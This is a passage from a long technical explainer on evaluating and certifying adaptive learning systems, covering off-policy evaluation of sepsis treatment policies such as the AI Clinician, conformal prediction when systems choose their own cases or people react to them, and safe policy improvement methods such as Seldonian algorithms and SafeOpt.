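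The weights work because an action chosen with probability *p* appears in a fraction *p* of cases and is counted 1/*p* times whenever it appears, so it counts once per case on average. This holds even if the learner changes the probabilities after every patient, as long as the log records the probability used for each choice.

The overlap condition from the section on hidden outcomes requires the old policy to have given some chance to every action the new policy might take. The hospital in the opening example violates it because it never treats a second patient after a failure. Suppose the hospital keeps a 10% chance of doing so. The second patient, if treated, then gets a weight of 10. This weighting removes the bias, since the expected estimate is exactly 50%, but it adds a lot of noise. If the treatment fails for the first patient and the second is treated and recovers, the estimate is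 (0 + 10)/2, or 500%.

The noise becomes overwhelming when treatment consists of many decisions, because the weight for a whole record is the product of the weights at each step. If the logged decisions match the new policy half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one record in a million matches throughout, and that record has a weight of about a million. A database of 17,000 patients would probably contain no such record. If the decisions match 90% of the time at each step, about 12% of records match throughout. Logged data are therefore much better for evaluating small changes to existing practice than new strategies.

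Researchers can avoid the weights by building a model of how patients respond and using it to estimate the new policy's results, but any errors in the model then carry over into the estimate. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026) estimated rewards for several herbal treatment policies this way. The AI policy scored 0.552, the doctors' actual decisions 0.063, and random decisions 0.061. Either the doctors' judgement added almost nothing, or the model left out the reasons for their decisions. The study notes that sicker patients got more intensive treatment, which distorts the raw comparison of doses.

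A "doubly robust" estimate combines weights with a model of outcomes, and is right if either the weights or the model is right. Both can be wrong if the records omit something important, like frailty in the radiotherapy example.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. They built it with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a sequence of actions from the rewards that eventually follow, such as survival.

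*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a system trained on data from 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. The system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests a dose of each treatment.

According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the AI Clinician analysed the records of 96,000 US patients and matched or beat the human doctors' decisions 98% of the time. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and patients did worse the further their doses were from its suggestions, according to the summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*.

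The 98% is based on an estimate of how patients would have done under the AI, not a count of patients who did better under it. IEEE Spectrum's *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* reported that the researchers tested the AI only on records, using about 17,000 cases for training and 79,000 for testing. The estimate depends on how likely doctors were to choose each dose. Hospitals don't record these probabilities, so researchers have to infer them from the same data, which leave out many of the doctors' reasons.

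The link between survival and agreement with the AI is weak evidence too. Suppose 200 patients share one of the 750 states, but doctors can see that 100 of them are much sicker. They give those 100 a high dose, and 40 die. They give the others a low dose, and 10 die. If the AI recommends the low dose for everyone in this state, the death rate is 10% where doctors agreed with it and 40% where they didn't, even if the dose makes no difference to survival.

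Studies of other drugs use the same comparison. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a 2025 review, reports an analysis of 28,232 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose is hard to get right. Patients whose doses agreed more often with an algorithm spent more time with their clotting in the target range. That could be because the algorithm is good, or because both doctors and algorithms do well with patients who are easy to dose.

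Later researchers have been more cautious about such results. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment with deep reinforcement learning*, write that work on learned sepsis treatment faces a "severe evaluation challenge", because sepsis is too poorly understood to say what counts as good treatment along the way. A policy that does well on average can also fail in particular kinds of cases. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared an AI system's recommendations with the original doctors' decisions for 6,928 past sepsis patients. The AI was better overall but significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors most need advice.

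### Tests of learned treatment policies outside the records

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician against four clinical hazards they had defined beforehand. This kind of test can reject plainly dangerous doses without estimating what would have happened to each patient, but it can't show that the remaining recommendations save lives.

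The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the next step, a plan to test the system in two UK National Health Service hospital trusts. The system would first run in "shadow mode", where doctors on duty don't see its recommendations, and then with them visible. Shadow mode shows how often the AI and the doctors disagree, but not who is right, since every patient still gets the doctors' treatment. The second stage was meant to check whether doctors accept the tool and whether it works technically. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a follow-up study in working intensive-care units. With 64 participants at two sites, that study is far too small to detect a realistic difference in deaths.

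Experiments with doctors have produced clearer results. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports that doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit changed 105 of 228 prescriptions after seeing the AI's suggestion. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 US critical-care physicians six complex cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. With less prescriptive advice, the figure was 42.9%.

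A hospital's actual policy combines the AI and its staff, as with the sepsis alarm, and this combination can perform much better or worse than the AI alone. Off-policy evaluation, however, usually estimates what would happen if the AI's policy replaced the doctors'.

A more recent study, OVISS, used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a second drug for patients whose blood pressure stays low on norepinephrine. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors. The official guideline suggests starting it at 0.25 to 0.5, but *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (2026) notes that this threshold comes from expert practice rather than randomized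 evidence.

*ABC'S of AI* (2026), a guide for doctors who read AI studies, says that OVISS found a larger reduction in deaths than expected, "warranting caution". Trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a relative reduction of about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. The guide adds that some earlier analyses support starting the drug sooner, so it is plausible that doing so reduces deaths, even if not by as much as OVISS found.

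The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that may settle part of the question. Each of 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternates between starting vasopressin at a low threshold (0.1) and a high one (0.4), and the main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial tests the same decision that OVISS studied, but not the learned policy, which adapts the timing to each patient. If early vasopressin helps, a simple threshold might provide most of the benefit.

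None of this shows that a learned sepsis policy improves survival. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a June 2026 review, lists the lack of prospective outcome studies as a limitation of sepsis AI and calls for them before deployment. Until such studies exist, estimates from logged data are a reason to run a trial but shouldn't count as evidence of safety.

### Planning the probabilities in advance

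Data from a learning system that chooses actions itself has an advantage over the AI Clinician's records, because the system's operator can set and record the probability of every action. The simplest fix is to give each action a fixed minimum probability, or floor. Over 10,000 patients, a 1% floor gives each treatment at least about 100 patients, enough to measure a success rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points. A 5% floor raises that to about 500 patients and narrows the margin to about 4.4 points, but more patients get a treatment that looks worse.

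The operator has to decide whether the system will randomize its choices before collecting the data. UCB1 always picks the treatment with the highest score, so each treatment has a probability of either 0 or 1, and weighting the records afterwards cannot correct for how the treatments were chosen. A certifier should ask for a log that contains, for every case, the facts the system used, the action it took, the probability of that action when it was chosen, and the outcome.

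Guo and Xu's weighted estimates from such a log centre on the right value even when the system's outcome model is wrong. Their intervals also had reliable coverage (the share of repeats in which an interval contains the true value) in simulations, including one based on a mobile-health study called HeartSteps. Guo and Xu prove that the floor may shrink over time, provided it does so more slowly than 1/*t*.

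A floor isn't enough by itself. The LinUCB runs that settled on two different rules had a floor of 1%. The weighted estimates from those runs were right on average, but they didn't follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume. A system that needs valid intervals should therefore combine a floor with an algorithm that settles on the same rule in every run. The proofs also cover only single decisions, so a floor doesn't solve the problem of long treatments.

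### Intervals that allow repeated checks

Operators usually look at their results before the planned end date. If they run an ordinary test ten times at equal intervals, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence intervals that are all valid at once, avoids this problem however often operators look and whenever they stop.

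Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses confidence sequences to test explanations of how neural networks work, but the mathematics applies to any outcome between 0 and 1. After *n* cases, the interval is

*V̂* ± *W* √(log(2/δ<sub>n</sub>) / (2*n*)), with δ<sub>n</sub> = 6δ/(π²*n*²).

Here δ is the total permitted chance of error, such as 5%, and *W* is the largest possible importance weight, which is 1 if the data need no weighting. The formula gives each look a share δ<sub>n</sub> of the permitted error, and the shares add up to δ.

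After 3,000 unweighted cases, the margin is 5.8 percentage points. A comparable interval for a single planned look has a margin of 2.5 points. The wider margin is a reasonable trade for being able to stop at any time. Weights widen the margin much more. With a floor of 1%, *W* can be 100 and the margin becomes 580 points, which is useless for a rate that can't exceed 100%. Reducing it to five points would take about 80 million cases.

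Better versions need less data when outcomes vary little. For each possible success rate, they track the stake of an imaginary gambler who bets against that rate. If the rate is correct, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever growing 20-fold, so the method discards any rate for which the stake grows that much. In Asiaee's experiments, certification took 10 to 30 times less data than with the simple formula. The reduction could be smaller in medicine, where outcomes often vary more.

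Both versions assume the cases keep coming from the same population. They make repeated checks safe, but they don't correct for patients who change or for a model that changes their outcomes. They also measure a fixed treatment or policy. A later section covers testing the learning algorithm itself.

### Rerunning the experiment on a computer

Confidence sequences are wide partly because they protect against every way of choosing the next case. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, get narrower intervals by using the algorithm that actually collected the data. To check whether a treatment's true success rate could be 40%, they do the following:

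1. They set this treatment's rate to 40% and estimate the rates of the other treatments from the data.
2. They raise the other treatments' rates slightly.
3. They simulate the whole experiment many times with the original algorithm.
4. They reject 40% if the real recorded rate is more extreme than nearly all the simulated ones.

The confidence interval contains every rate that this test does not reject. Raising the other treatments' rates in the second step compensates for errors in estimating them. In common designs, fewer patients receive the treatment in question when the other treatments perform better, so raising those rates makes the test more cautious. Without this adjustment, the test erred up to 12% more often than intended in one simple design.

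Cho and colleagues tested the method in simulated experiments with 200 to 1,600 participants and three treatments, whose success rates were between 45% and 55%. For the worst treatment, the method's 90% intervals were up to 50% narrower than those of the next best method, with similar coverage. The team ran only 200 simulations of each setting, so the measured coverage is uncertain by a few percentage points.

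They also reanalysed a real experiment in which 1,000 people responded to different wordings of political ballot proposals. The intervals for the three least popular proposals shrank by up to about half, while those for the most popular ones grew slightly. Nobody knows the true level of support, so the reanalysis shows how wide the intervals are but not whether they are correct.

The method requires the exact algorithm because the simulation has to repeat every choice. This is realistic for an online experiment but much harder in a hospital where doctors override the system, since the simulation would also have to reproduce the doctors' decisions. The proofs cover three kinds of design and hold only for large samples.

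### What researchers measure and what they leave out

*Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies in which earlier results influenced who got which treatment. The studies used many different corrections, with no agreed standard. The evidence came mostly from theory and simulation, and only two studies reported the outcomes of real trials.

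Song and colleagues also counted how many studies put a number on each kind of error, among those for which it was relevant:

| Measure | Studies that reported a figure |
|---|---|
| Power (the chance of detecting a real difference) | 26 of 32 |
| Rate of false positives | 23 of 32 |
| Bias of the estimates | 8 of 35 |
| Coverage of the intervals | 5 of 12 |

Certifiers most need the last two measures in the table. A limit on harm specifies how large a rate can be, and a test that only detects a difference between two treatments doesn't show whether the rate is within that limit.

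The review also shows how much statistical power a trial can lose when a learner assigns most patients to the better treatment. In a simulated trial with 116 patients, an algorithm called the Gittins index assigned 87.9% of them to the better treatment, compared with 50% under equal randomization. Only about 14 patients received the other treatment, and power fell from 90.0% to 23.7%.

A trial can give more participants the better treatment without losing statistical power. Another simulated trial, with 600 participants, assigned treatments based partly on patients' characteristics and used an analysis designed for data collected this way. It gave the better treatment to 58.4% of participants and had a power of 85.0%, compared with 74.2% for equal randomization with a standard test. The false positive rate was 5.24%, close to the intended 5%.

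## Error bounds for systems that choose their next cases

The intervals in the previous section describe averages, such as a treatment's success rate. A doctor who acts on a single prediction also needs to know how far off that prediction could be. Conformal prediction turns any model's outputs into sets that contain the true answer with a chosen frequency, even if the model is poor.

### Ranking past errors

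Suppose a model predicts a patient's clotting time after a dose of heparin, and a hospital wants ranges that contain the true time for 90% of patients. It takes 99 past patients whose records it didn't use for training and does the following:

1. It calculates the size of the model's error for each patient, in seconds.
2. It ranks the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the 90th smallest, say 12 seconds.
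4. For the next patient, it reports the prediction plus or minus 12 seconds. A prediction of 70 seconds becomes a range from 58 to 82.

This works because the next patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, provided nothing sets this patient apart from the other 99. The new error therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts the true time inside the range.

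A bad model produces wide ranges rather than false ones. For yes-or-no questions, the range is a set of answers, and "sepsis or no sepsis" is always right but useless. With eight or fewer past errors to work from, a 90% range has to include every possible answer.

Coverage here means the share of new cases whose true answer falls in the range. The 90% is an average over many hospitals that each follow this procedure with their own data. A single hospital with 99 past errors has about a 6% chance of ending up with coverage below 85%. With 999 errors, that chance is negligible. (Researchers call the ranking step "calibration", which is different from the calibration of risk scores described earlier.)

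### When the system picks the next case

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. If someone shuffled the 100 records, nobody could tell which came last. Independent patients from an unchanging source are exchangeable.

When a system picks its next case from past results, its records are not exchangeable, meaning that some orderings are more likely than others. Suppose a heparin pump has given only low and medium doses, and its model now predicts that a high dose would work faster. If the pump gives the high dose, a reader can tell which record came last. The model's error on that dose is also likely to be among the largest, because the model has no data on similar doses and the pump tends to pick doses whose benefit the model overestimates.

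In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) adapted conformal prediction to what they call feedback covariate shift, where past results influence which case comes next but the relation between a case and its outcome stays the same. Their main example is an engineer who measures the brightness of some proteins, trains a model on the measurements, and uses it to choose a new protein to make. The measurements affect which protein the engineer chooses, but not how bright any given protein is.

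The sepsis model from the first section breaks this assumption, because patients with the same readings had a 22% risk before the flags and 12% afterwards. A pump that sets its own doses could satisfy the assumption if a "case" means the patient's recorded facts and the dose together.

The repair keeps the ranking but gives some errors more weight than others. The weight of a case is

(probability that the system would pick it) / (probability that the original data collection would have picked it).

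This resembles the importance weights in the previous section, except that the system's choices depend on its data. Any of the 100 cases could have come last, so for each past case, the method calculates how likely the system would have been to pick it after training on the other 98 past cases and the new one. Since the new case's outcome is unknown, the method repeats this for every possible outcome and keeps those whose error is not unusually large.

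If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary conformal prediction. But if the new case has 12 times the weight of each of the 99 past cases, it has 12/111 of the total weight, or 10.8%. That is more than the permitted 10% error, so the range includes every possible answer. A pump that moves too far from its data therefore gets ranges that are too wide to use, rather than misleading ones.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness was already known. They trained models on 96 to 384 variants and let an algorithm pick a new one, 2,000 times for each setting. Coverage for blue fluorescence was close to the 90% target and never above 92.4%. When the algorithm strongly favoured high predictions and had little data, many ranges spanned every brightness in the dataset. In a second test, on the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy,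 coverage was again close to 90%. But at the most aggressive setting, more than 17% of the chosen proteins got infinite ranges.

In the fluorescence test, simpler weights that ignore how the choice depends on the data often gave wider, and therefore safer, ranges. No theorem guarantees this elsewhere. Protein design is also an unusually easy setting, because engineers know the probability of every choice. A hospital would know these probabilities only if its system randomized and logged its choices and doctors didn't override them.

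### Extending the guarantee to any data

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that suitable weights exist however the data came about, as long as the data have a probability density *f*. The weight of case *i* is

(sum of *f* over all orders in which *i* comes last) / (sum of *f* over all orders).

If the cases are exchangeable, every order has the same density, so each of 100 cases gets a weight of 1/100. Otherwise the formula can't be computed in practice, because 100 cases have about 10<sup>158</sup> possible orders and nobody knows *f*.

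The second obstacle disappears when the relation between cases and outcomes stays fixed and the system knows the probabilities of its own choices. The unknown parts of *f* are then the same for every order and cancel out. There are also fewer orders to consider, because the order of the initial random sample doesn't matter. With 32 initial cases and five chosen ones, about 52 million orders remain. Using only the last two choices reduces this to 1,332, but the proof covers only the exact weights, not this approximation.

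In tests on protein design, the approximation kept coverage at or above the target for all five steps, while ordinary conformal prediction and the 2022 method both fell below it at some steps. With neural networks, using the last three or four choices was enough to maintain coverage for ten steps, although some prediction ranges were infinite. In another test, the system repeatedly collected outcomes for the cases with the most uncertain predictions, and coverage held for 70 steps.

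Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, approximate the weights differently. They build a table of the probability that each case belongs in each position, then use a fast standard algorithm to adjust it until every row and column adds up to 1.

All these ranges are valid for a policy that the operator fixed in advance, but they can fail if the operator uses them to choose the policy. Suppose 20 candidate policies each cause harm in 6% of cases, and the operator deploys the one with the lowest estimate, say 3%. That estimate is low only by chance, and the policy still causes harm in 6% of cases. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by starting from a policy known to be safe and moving towards bolder ones, stopping before the estimated risk, corrected for limited data, exceeds the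 limit.

### When people react to the system

A car that plans its route around pedestrians changes how they walk. If it learns how far they usually stray from their predicted paths and then drives closer to them, they may stray further. The outcome itself depends on the policy, so the weights above no longer work.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a safety margin at every update:

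1. The car starts with a safety radius around each predicted path that is known to be large enough.
2. It follows the same plan 1,000 times and ranks how far the pedestrian strayed each time.
3. It takes the 939th smallest deviation. Ordinary conformal prediction would take the 901st, but the higher rank gives 95% confidence that this particular sample achieves 90% coverage.
4. It adds a margin for the most that the pedestrian's behaviour could shift in response to the new plan.
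5. It makes a new plan with the resulting radius and repeats the process.

The margin depends on the new plan, which depends on the radius, which includes the margin. If the deviation can grow by at most κ metres for every metre by which the radius changes, this circle has a simple solution. When the measured cut-off *q* is smaller than the current radius *r*, the new radius is

(*q* + κ*r*) / (1 + κ).

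In a simulation with drones, *r* was 8 metres, *q* was about 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the first update reduced the radius to 3.82 metres. By the fifth update it was about 1 metre.

In the pedestrian simulation, coverage stayed at the 90% target throughout. With recalibration but no margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds, then recovered. Calibrating only once also led to coverage near zero. The drone simulation is weaker evidence for the margin, because there were no collisions with or without it. The other drones had already learned to avoid collisions, so their behaviour hardly changed.

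The method requires a reliable value for κ, and the formula works only if κ is below 1. Physics limits how far a pedestrian can move in a second, but nothing similar limits how quickly doctors lose trust in an alert. A hospital would therefore have to estimate κ from earlier updates and assume, without a guarantee, that it will be no higher for the next one.

### Coverage once everything has settled

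Another approach is to recalibrate until the system and the people around it stop changing. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) proves that this works if a change in one round always causes a smaller change in the next. Binny and Dixit tested the approach on simulated vehicles that had to cross each other's paths. A miss means that a vehicle's true position fell outside the predicted region, and success means reaching the goal in time without a collision.

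| Method | Misses, two vehicles (limit 15%) | Success | Misses, three vehicles (limit 10%) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrate repeatedly | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrate and retrain repeatedly | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once was far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three, so an operator can't assume that ignoring people's reactions is safe. With three vehicles, repeated recalibration alone slightly exceeded the limit. The regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, so a pause in the changes doesn't prove that a system has settled.

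In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) work out how much data this approach needs. They study coverage for a stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged. They measure feedback by *L*, the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model.

The bank from the section on retraining, where the default rate equals 40% plus half the predicted risk, has an *L* of 0.5. Its predictions settle at 80%. If the 40% were really 41%, they would settle at 82%, so feedback doubles the error. Halving the error to make up for this takes about four times as much data. In the worst case, feedback multiplies the data needed by about 1/(1 − *L*)², which is 4 when *L* is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.9. At the first hospital in that section, higher predicted risk led to fewer complications, so feedback shrank such errors.

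When *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and useful sets in every setting. Suppose the outcome rate is always 0.1 percentage points above the prediction in one city and 0.1 points below it in another. At a prediction of 50%, the rates are 50.1% and 49.9%, which are almost impossible to tell apart. But with repeated retraining, the first city's rate drifts towards 100% and the second's towards zero. The gap could be too small to detect however much data a certifier collects. A particular system with strong feedback may still be predictable, but the certifier would need evidence beyond the value of *L*.

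For a lender with a cut-off score, Mahrous and Di Pietro calculate *L* by multiplying the effect of a loan on the chance of default by the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan raises the chance of default by ten percentage points and the highest density is 3 (on a score from 0 to 1), *L* is 0.3 and the lender needs about twice as much data. The example unrealistically assumes that the lender also sees outcomes for the people it refuses.

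Another test used real credit data and simulated applicants who altered their details to get better scores. As the manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of ranges based on old records fell well below 90%. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but made the ranges much wider.

A hospital can avoid estimating *L* if it locks a model, collects outcomes while doctors use it, and ranks the model's errors. The resulting ranges are valid for that version as long as people keep behaving the same way. If doctors start to act on the ranges, their behaviour may change again.

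### Average, stepwise and group coverage

A 90% coverage guarantee can mean several things. Adaptive methods, which widen their ranges after a miss and narrow them after a success, guarantee coverage only on average over time. They need few assumptions about how the data change, but a system that is right for the first 900 patients and wrong for the next 100 also has 90% coverage over time. In the 70-step test by Prinster and colleagues, an adaptive method fell below the target. These methods also need outcomes soon after each prediction, which is difficult with loans that take years to repay.

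Coverage *at each step* means that the next case has a 90% chance of falling in its range, whenever it arrives. That chance may still be an average over all the data the system might have collected. Suppose an operator limits the average risk of harm to 5%. A learning procedure would meet this limit if it produced a harmless policy nine times out of ten and a policy that harms 50% of people the tenth time. Guo and colleagues therefore limit the probability that the deployed policy exceeds the permitted risk, though their proof holds only as the amount of data grows without bound. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) limits the average risk at each step in settings where deployment changes the data.

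Coverage for each kind of patient or client is a separate requirement from overall coverage. If a hospital's ranges are right for 95% of 900 ordinary patients but only 45% of 100 dialysis patients, overall coverage is still 90%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) gives a separate guarantee for each class of robot in a team, such as ground and aerial robots, after every update.

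| Method | When coverage holds | For each group? | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive methods | On average over time | No | Outcomes soon after each prediction |
| Fannjiang and colleagues | For the next choice, averaged over possible data | No | The probability of each choice |
| Prinster and colleagues (exact weights) | At each step, averaged over possible data | No | The probability of each choice |
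| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | At each update, with a stated confidence | No | A limit on people's reactions |
| Binny and Dixit; Mahrous and Di Pietro | Once the system has settled | No | That feedback is weak enough to settle |
| Cherenson and Panagou | At each update, with a stated confidence | Yes | A limit on reactions for each group |

A certifier needs coverage, with a stated confidence, for every version in use and every group the certificate names. Only Cherenson and Panagou's method offers all of this, and they developed it for robots. To use it, a hospital would have to find a limit on how much each group's errors could change after an update, which is harder than finding one for the whole population.

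Even this would limit only prediction errors, not harm. In the ECMO example, every prediction of death came true, including those for patients whom treatment would have saved.

Under the cut-off formula that Cherenson and Panagou use, each group needs at least 29 independent cases for 95% confidence in 90% coverage, and at least 299 for the same confidence in 99% coverage. With only 29 cases, the range has to be as wide as the largest error among them. Cherenson and Panagou count a whole mission as one case, however many robots took part, because robots on the same mission affect each other. If patients on a ward share staff who react to the same alerts, 29 patients from that ward may count as far fewer than 29 cases.

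## Limiting what a system may try while it learns

The weighted ranges in the previous section become too wide to be useful for doses far from those in a heparin pump's data. A pump that therefore avoids such a dose never learns whether it works better, but trying the dose gives a patient a treatment that nobody knows to be safe.

Trying an uncertain action often gives a better result on average than avoiding it. Suppose a hospital expects 10,000 future patients, and a new dose has a 20% chance of raising the success rate by five percentage points and an 80% chance of lowering it by five. Testing the dose on 200 patients causes six extra failures on average. If the test correctly shows whether the dose is better, it also leads to an average of 100 extra successes among later patients. But the most likely result is ten extra failures among the test patients and no benefit to later ones. A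 lender can limit the harm from testing by making only small loans at random, but a pump that gives small doses of heparin collects little information about the effects of large ones.

### Changing the policy only with enough evidence

A cautious operator keeps the current policy until the data show that a new one is better. Suppose the current policy is known to succeed in 68% of cases, and the new one succeeded in 72% of its test cases. Hoeffding's bound, which works for any outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a lower limit on the new policy's true success rate. With 95% confidence, the rate is at least

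72% − √(ln(1/0.05) / (2*n*)),

where *n* is the number of test cases. With 500 cases, the limit is 66.5%, so the operator keeps the current policy. With 1,000 cases, it is 68.1%, so the operator switches.

This rule also rejects many real improvements. If the new policy's true success rate is 72%, a test on 1,000 cases rejects it about 46% of the time, and a test on 2,000 cases about 10%. If the recorded gain is one percentage point instead of four, the operator needs about 15,000 cases to prove it. And if the 68% is itself an estimate, proving a recorded gain of four points takes about 4,600 cases under each policy.

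Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned the rule into a learning algorithm. The user supplies past records that show which policy handled each case, a minimum level of performance, and a permitted chance of error δ. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It uses a fifth of the records for training and keeps the rest for testing.
2. It searches the training records for the policy that should perform best among those likely to pass the test.
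3. It uses the test records to calculate a lower limit on this policy's performance.
4. It proposes the policy if the limit reaches the minimum. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Testing a single candidate policy avoids the error, described in the previous section, of choosing from many policies one that scored best by chance. The probability of proposing a policy below the minimum is at most δ.

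The algorithm reweights old records, as in off-policy evaluation, so nobody has to try the new policy on patients first. However, if the largest weight is 5, the example needs about 23,000 cases instead of 940. The method safely uses the results of past exploration, but it doesn't specify how a pump should explore new doses.

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control problems and on real data from online advertising. In one of the simulations, the method found an improvement after 900 runs with their strictest bound and after as few as 50 with approximate bounds. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, although it was set to allow 5%. These error rates come from a version that reuses old test records to save data, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover it after the first change of policy.

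The harm that an operator wants to avoid is often different from the goal. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user define the harm separately. They call their algorithms "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Such an algorithm must satisfy

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where *a*(*D*) is the policy that the algorithm returns after training on the data *D*, and *g* is above zero if that policy is unacceptably harmful.

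One test of the Seldonian algorithm used a simulator of human metabolism. The algorithm adjusted the insulin that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before meals, and "harm" meant more low blood sugar than under the initial policy. In 200 trials, it never made a change that increased low blood sugar. By the rule of three, this puts its failure rate in the simulator below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A standard algorithm often made harmful changes, even though its goal included a penalty for low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm needed one to five months of data before it could improve the treatment, and its designers say it isn't meant for direct clinical use.

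These guarantees cover one update at a time. The 2015 paper originally claimed that over any number of updates, the chance of ever accepting a bad policy was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to *k*δ for *k* updates. With monthly updates and a δ of 5%, the limit after a year is therefore 60%, not 10%. An operator who wants to keep it at 5% for the whole year can test each update at about 0.4%, which raises the number of cases in the example from about 940 to 1,700. (A later section covers streams of updates in more detail.)

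A more recent design uses the same rule for self-driving cars. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), the car adopts a new driving policy only if the lower limit on the new policy's performance is above the current policy's estimated performance. But the design treats the current policy's estimate as exact. If the test data understate the current policy's performance, the threshold for replacing it is too low.

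### Widening the range of safe settings

Bayesian optimization looks for the best setting of a machine or treatment in few trials, using a statistical model to decide what to try next. Safe Bayesian optimization also restricts each trial to settings that should meet a safety limit, and it moves towards new settings in small steps.

Suppose heparin must not push a patient's clotting time above 100 seconds. The pump has been giving 10 units per kilogram per hour, and measurements show with high confidence that the clotting time at this dose is at most 80 seconds. Its makers assume that each extra unit adds at most 5 seconds. The pump may then try up to 14 units, because 80 + 4 × 5 = 100. If measurements at 14 units show a clotting time of at most 90 seconds, the pump may go up to 16.

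Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed the best-known algorithm of this kind, SafeOpt. It works with a response that must stay above a threshold *h*, such as a patient's comfort. A new setting *x*′ counts as safe if some setting *x* that is already in the safe range satisfies

ℓ(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*,

where ℓ(*x*) is the lower confidence limit on the response at *x*, *d* is the distance between the settings, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the response can change. The algorithm has four steps:

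1. It starts from at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. It estimates the response at every setting, with a confidence interval, and applies the rule to find the current safe range.
3. Within this range, it picks out the settings that might be the best and those that might extend the range, and tries the one with the most uncertain response.
4. It adds the result to its data and returns to step 2.

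If the assumptions hold, then with probability 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds nearly the best setting that it can reach safely. A simpler version that always chose the most promising safe setting sometimes got stuck, because it skipped unpromising settings at the edge of the range that would have shown better ones to be safe.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on records of 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord in injured rats. The algorithm looked for the electrode settings that produced the strongest leg-muscle activity. Responses below a threshold counted as unsafe because bad settings are often painful and slow down recovery. Over 300 choices, SafeOpt very rarely picked a setting whose response fell below the threshold, while an ordinary algorithm did so quickly. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used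 the same algorithm to tune small four-rotor aircraft, starting from one safe set of controller settings.

SafeOpt explores only the group of safe settings it starts in. If painful electrode settings separate that group from a better safe one, it won't reach the better one. *BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to vibrations driven by heat, points out this problem.

A wrong value of *L* is more dangerous. If each extra unit of heparin really adds 10 seconds instead of 5, the pump's first step could take the clotting time to 120 seconds.

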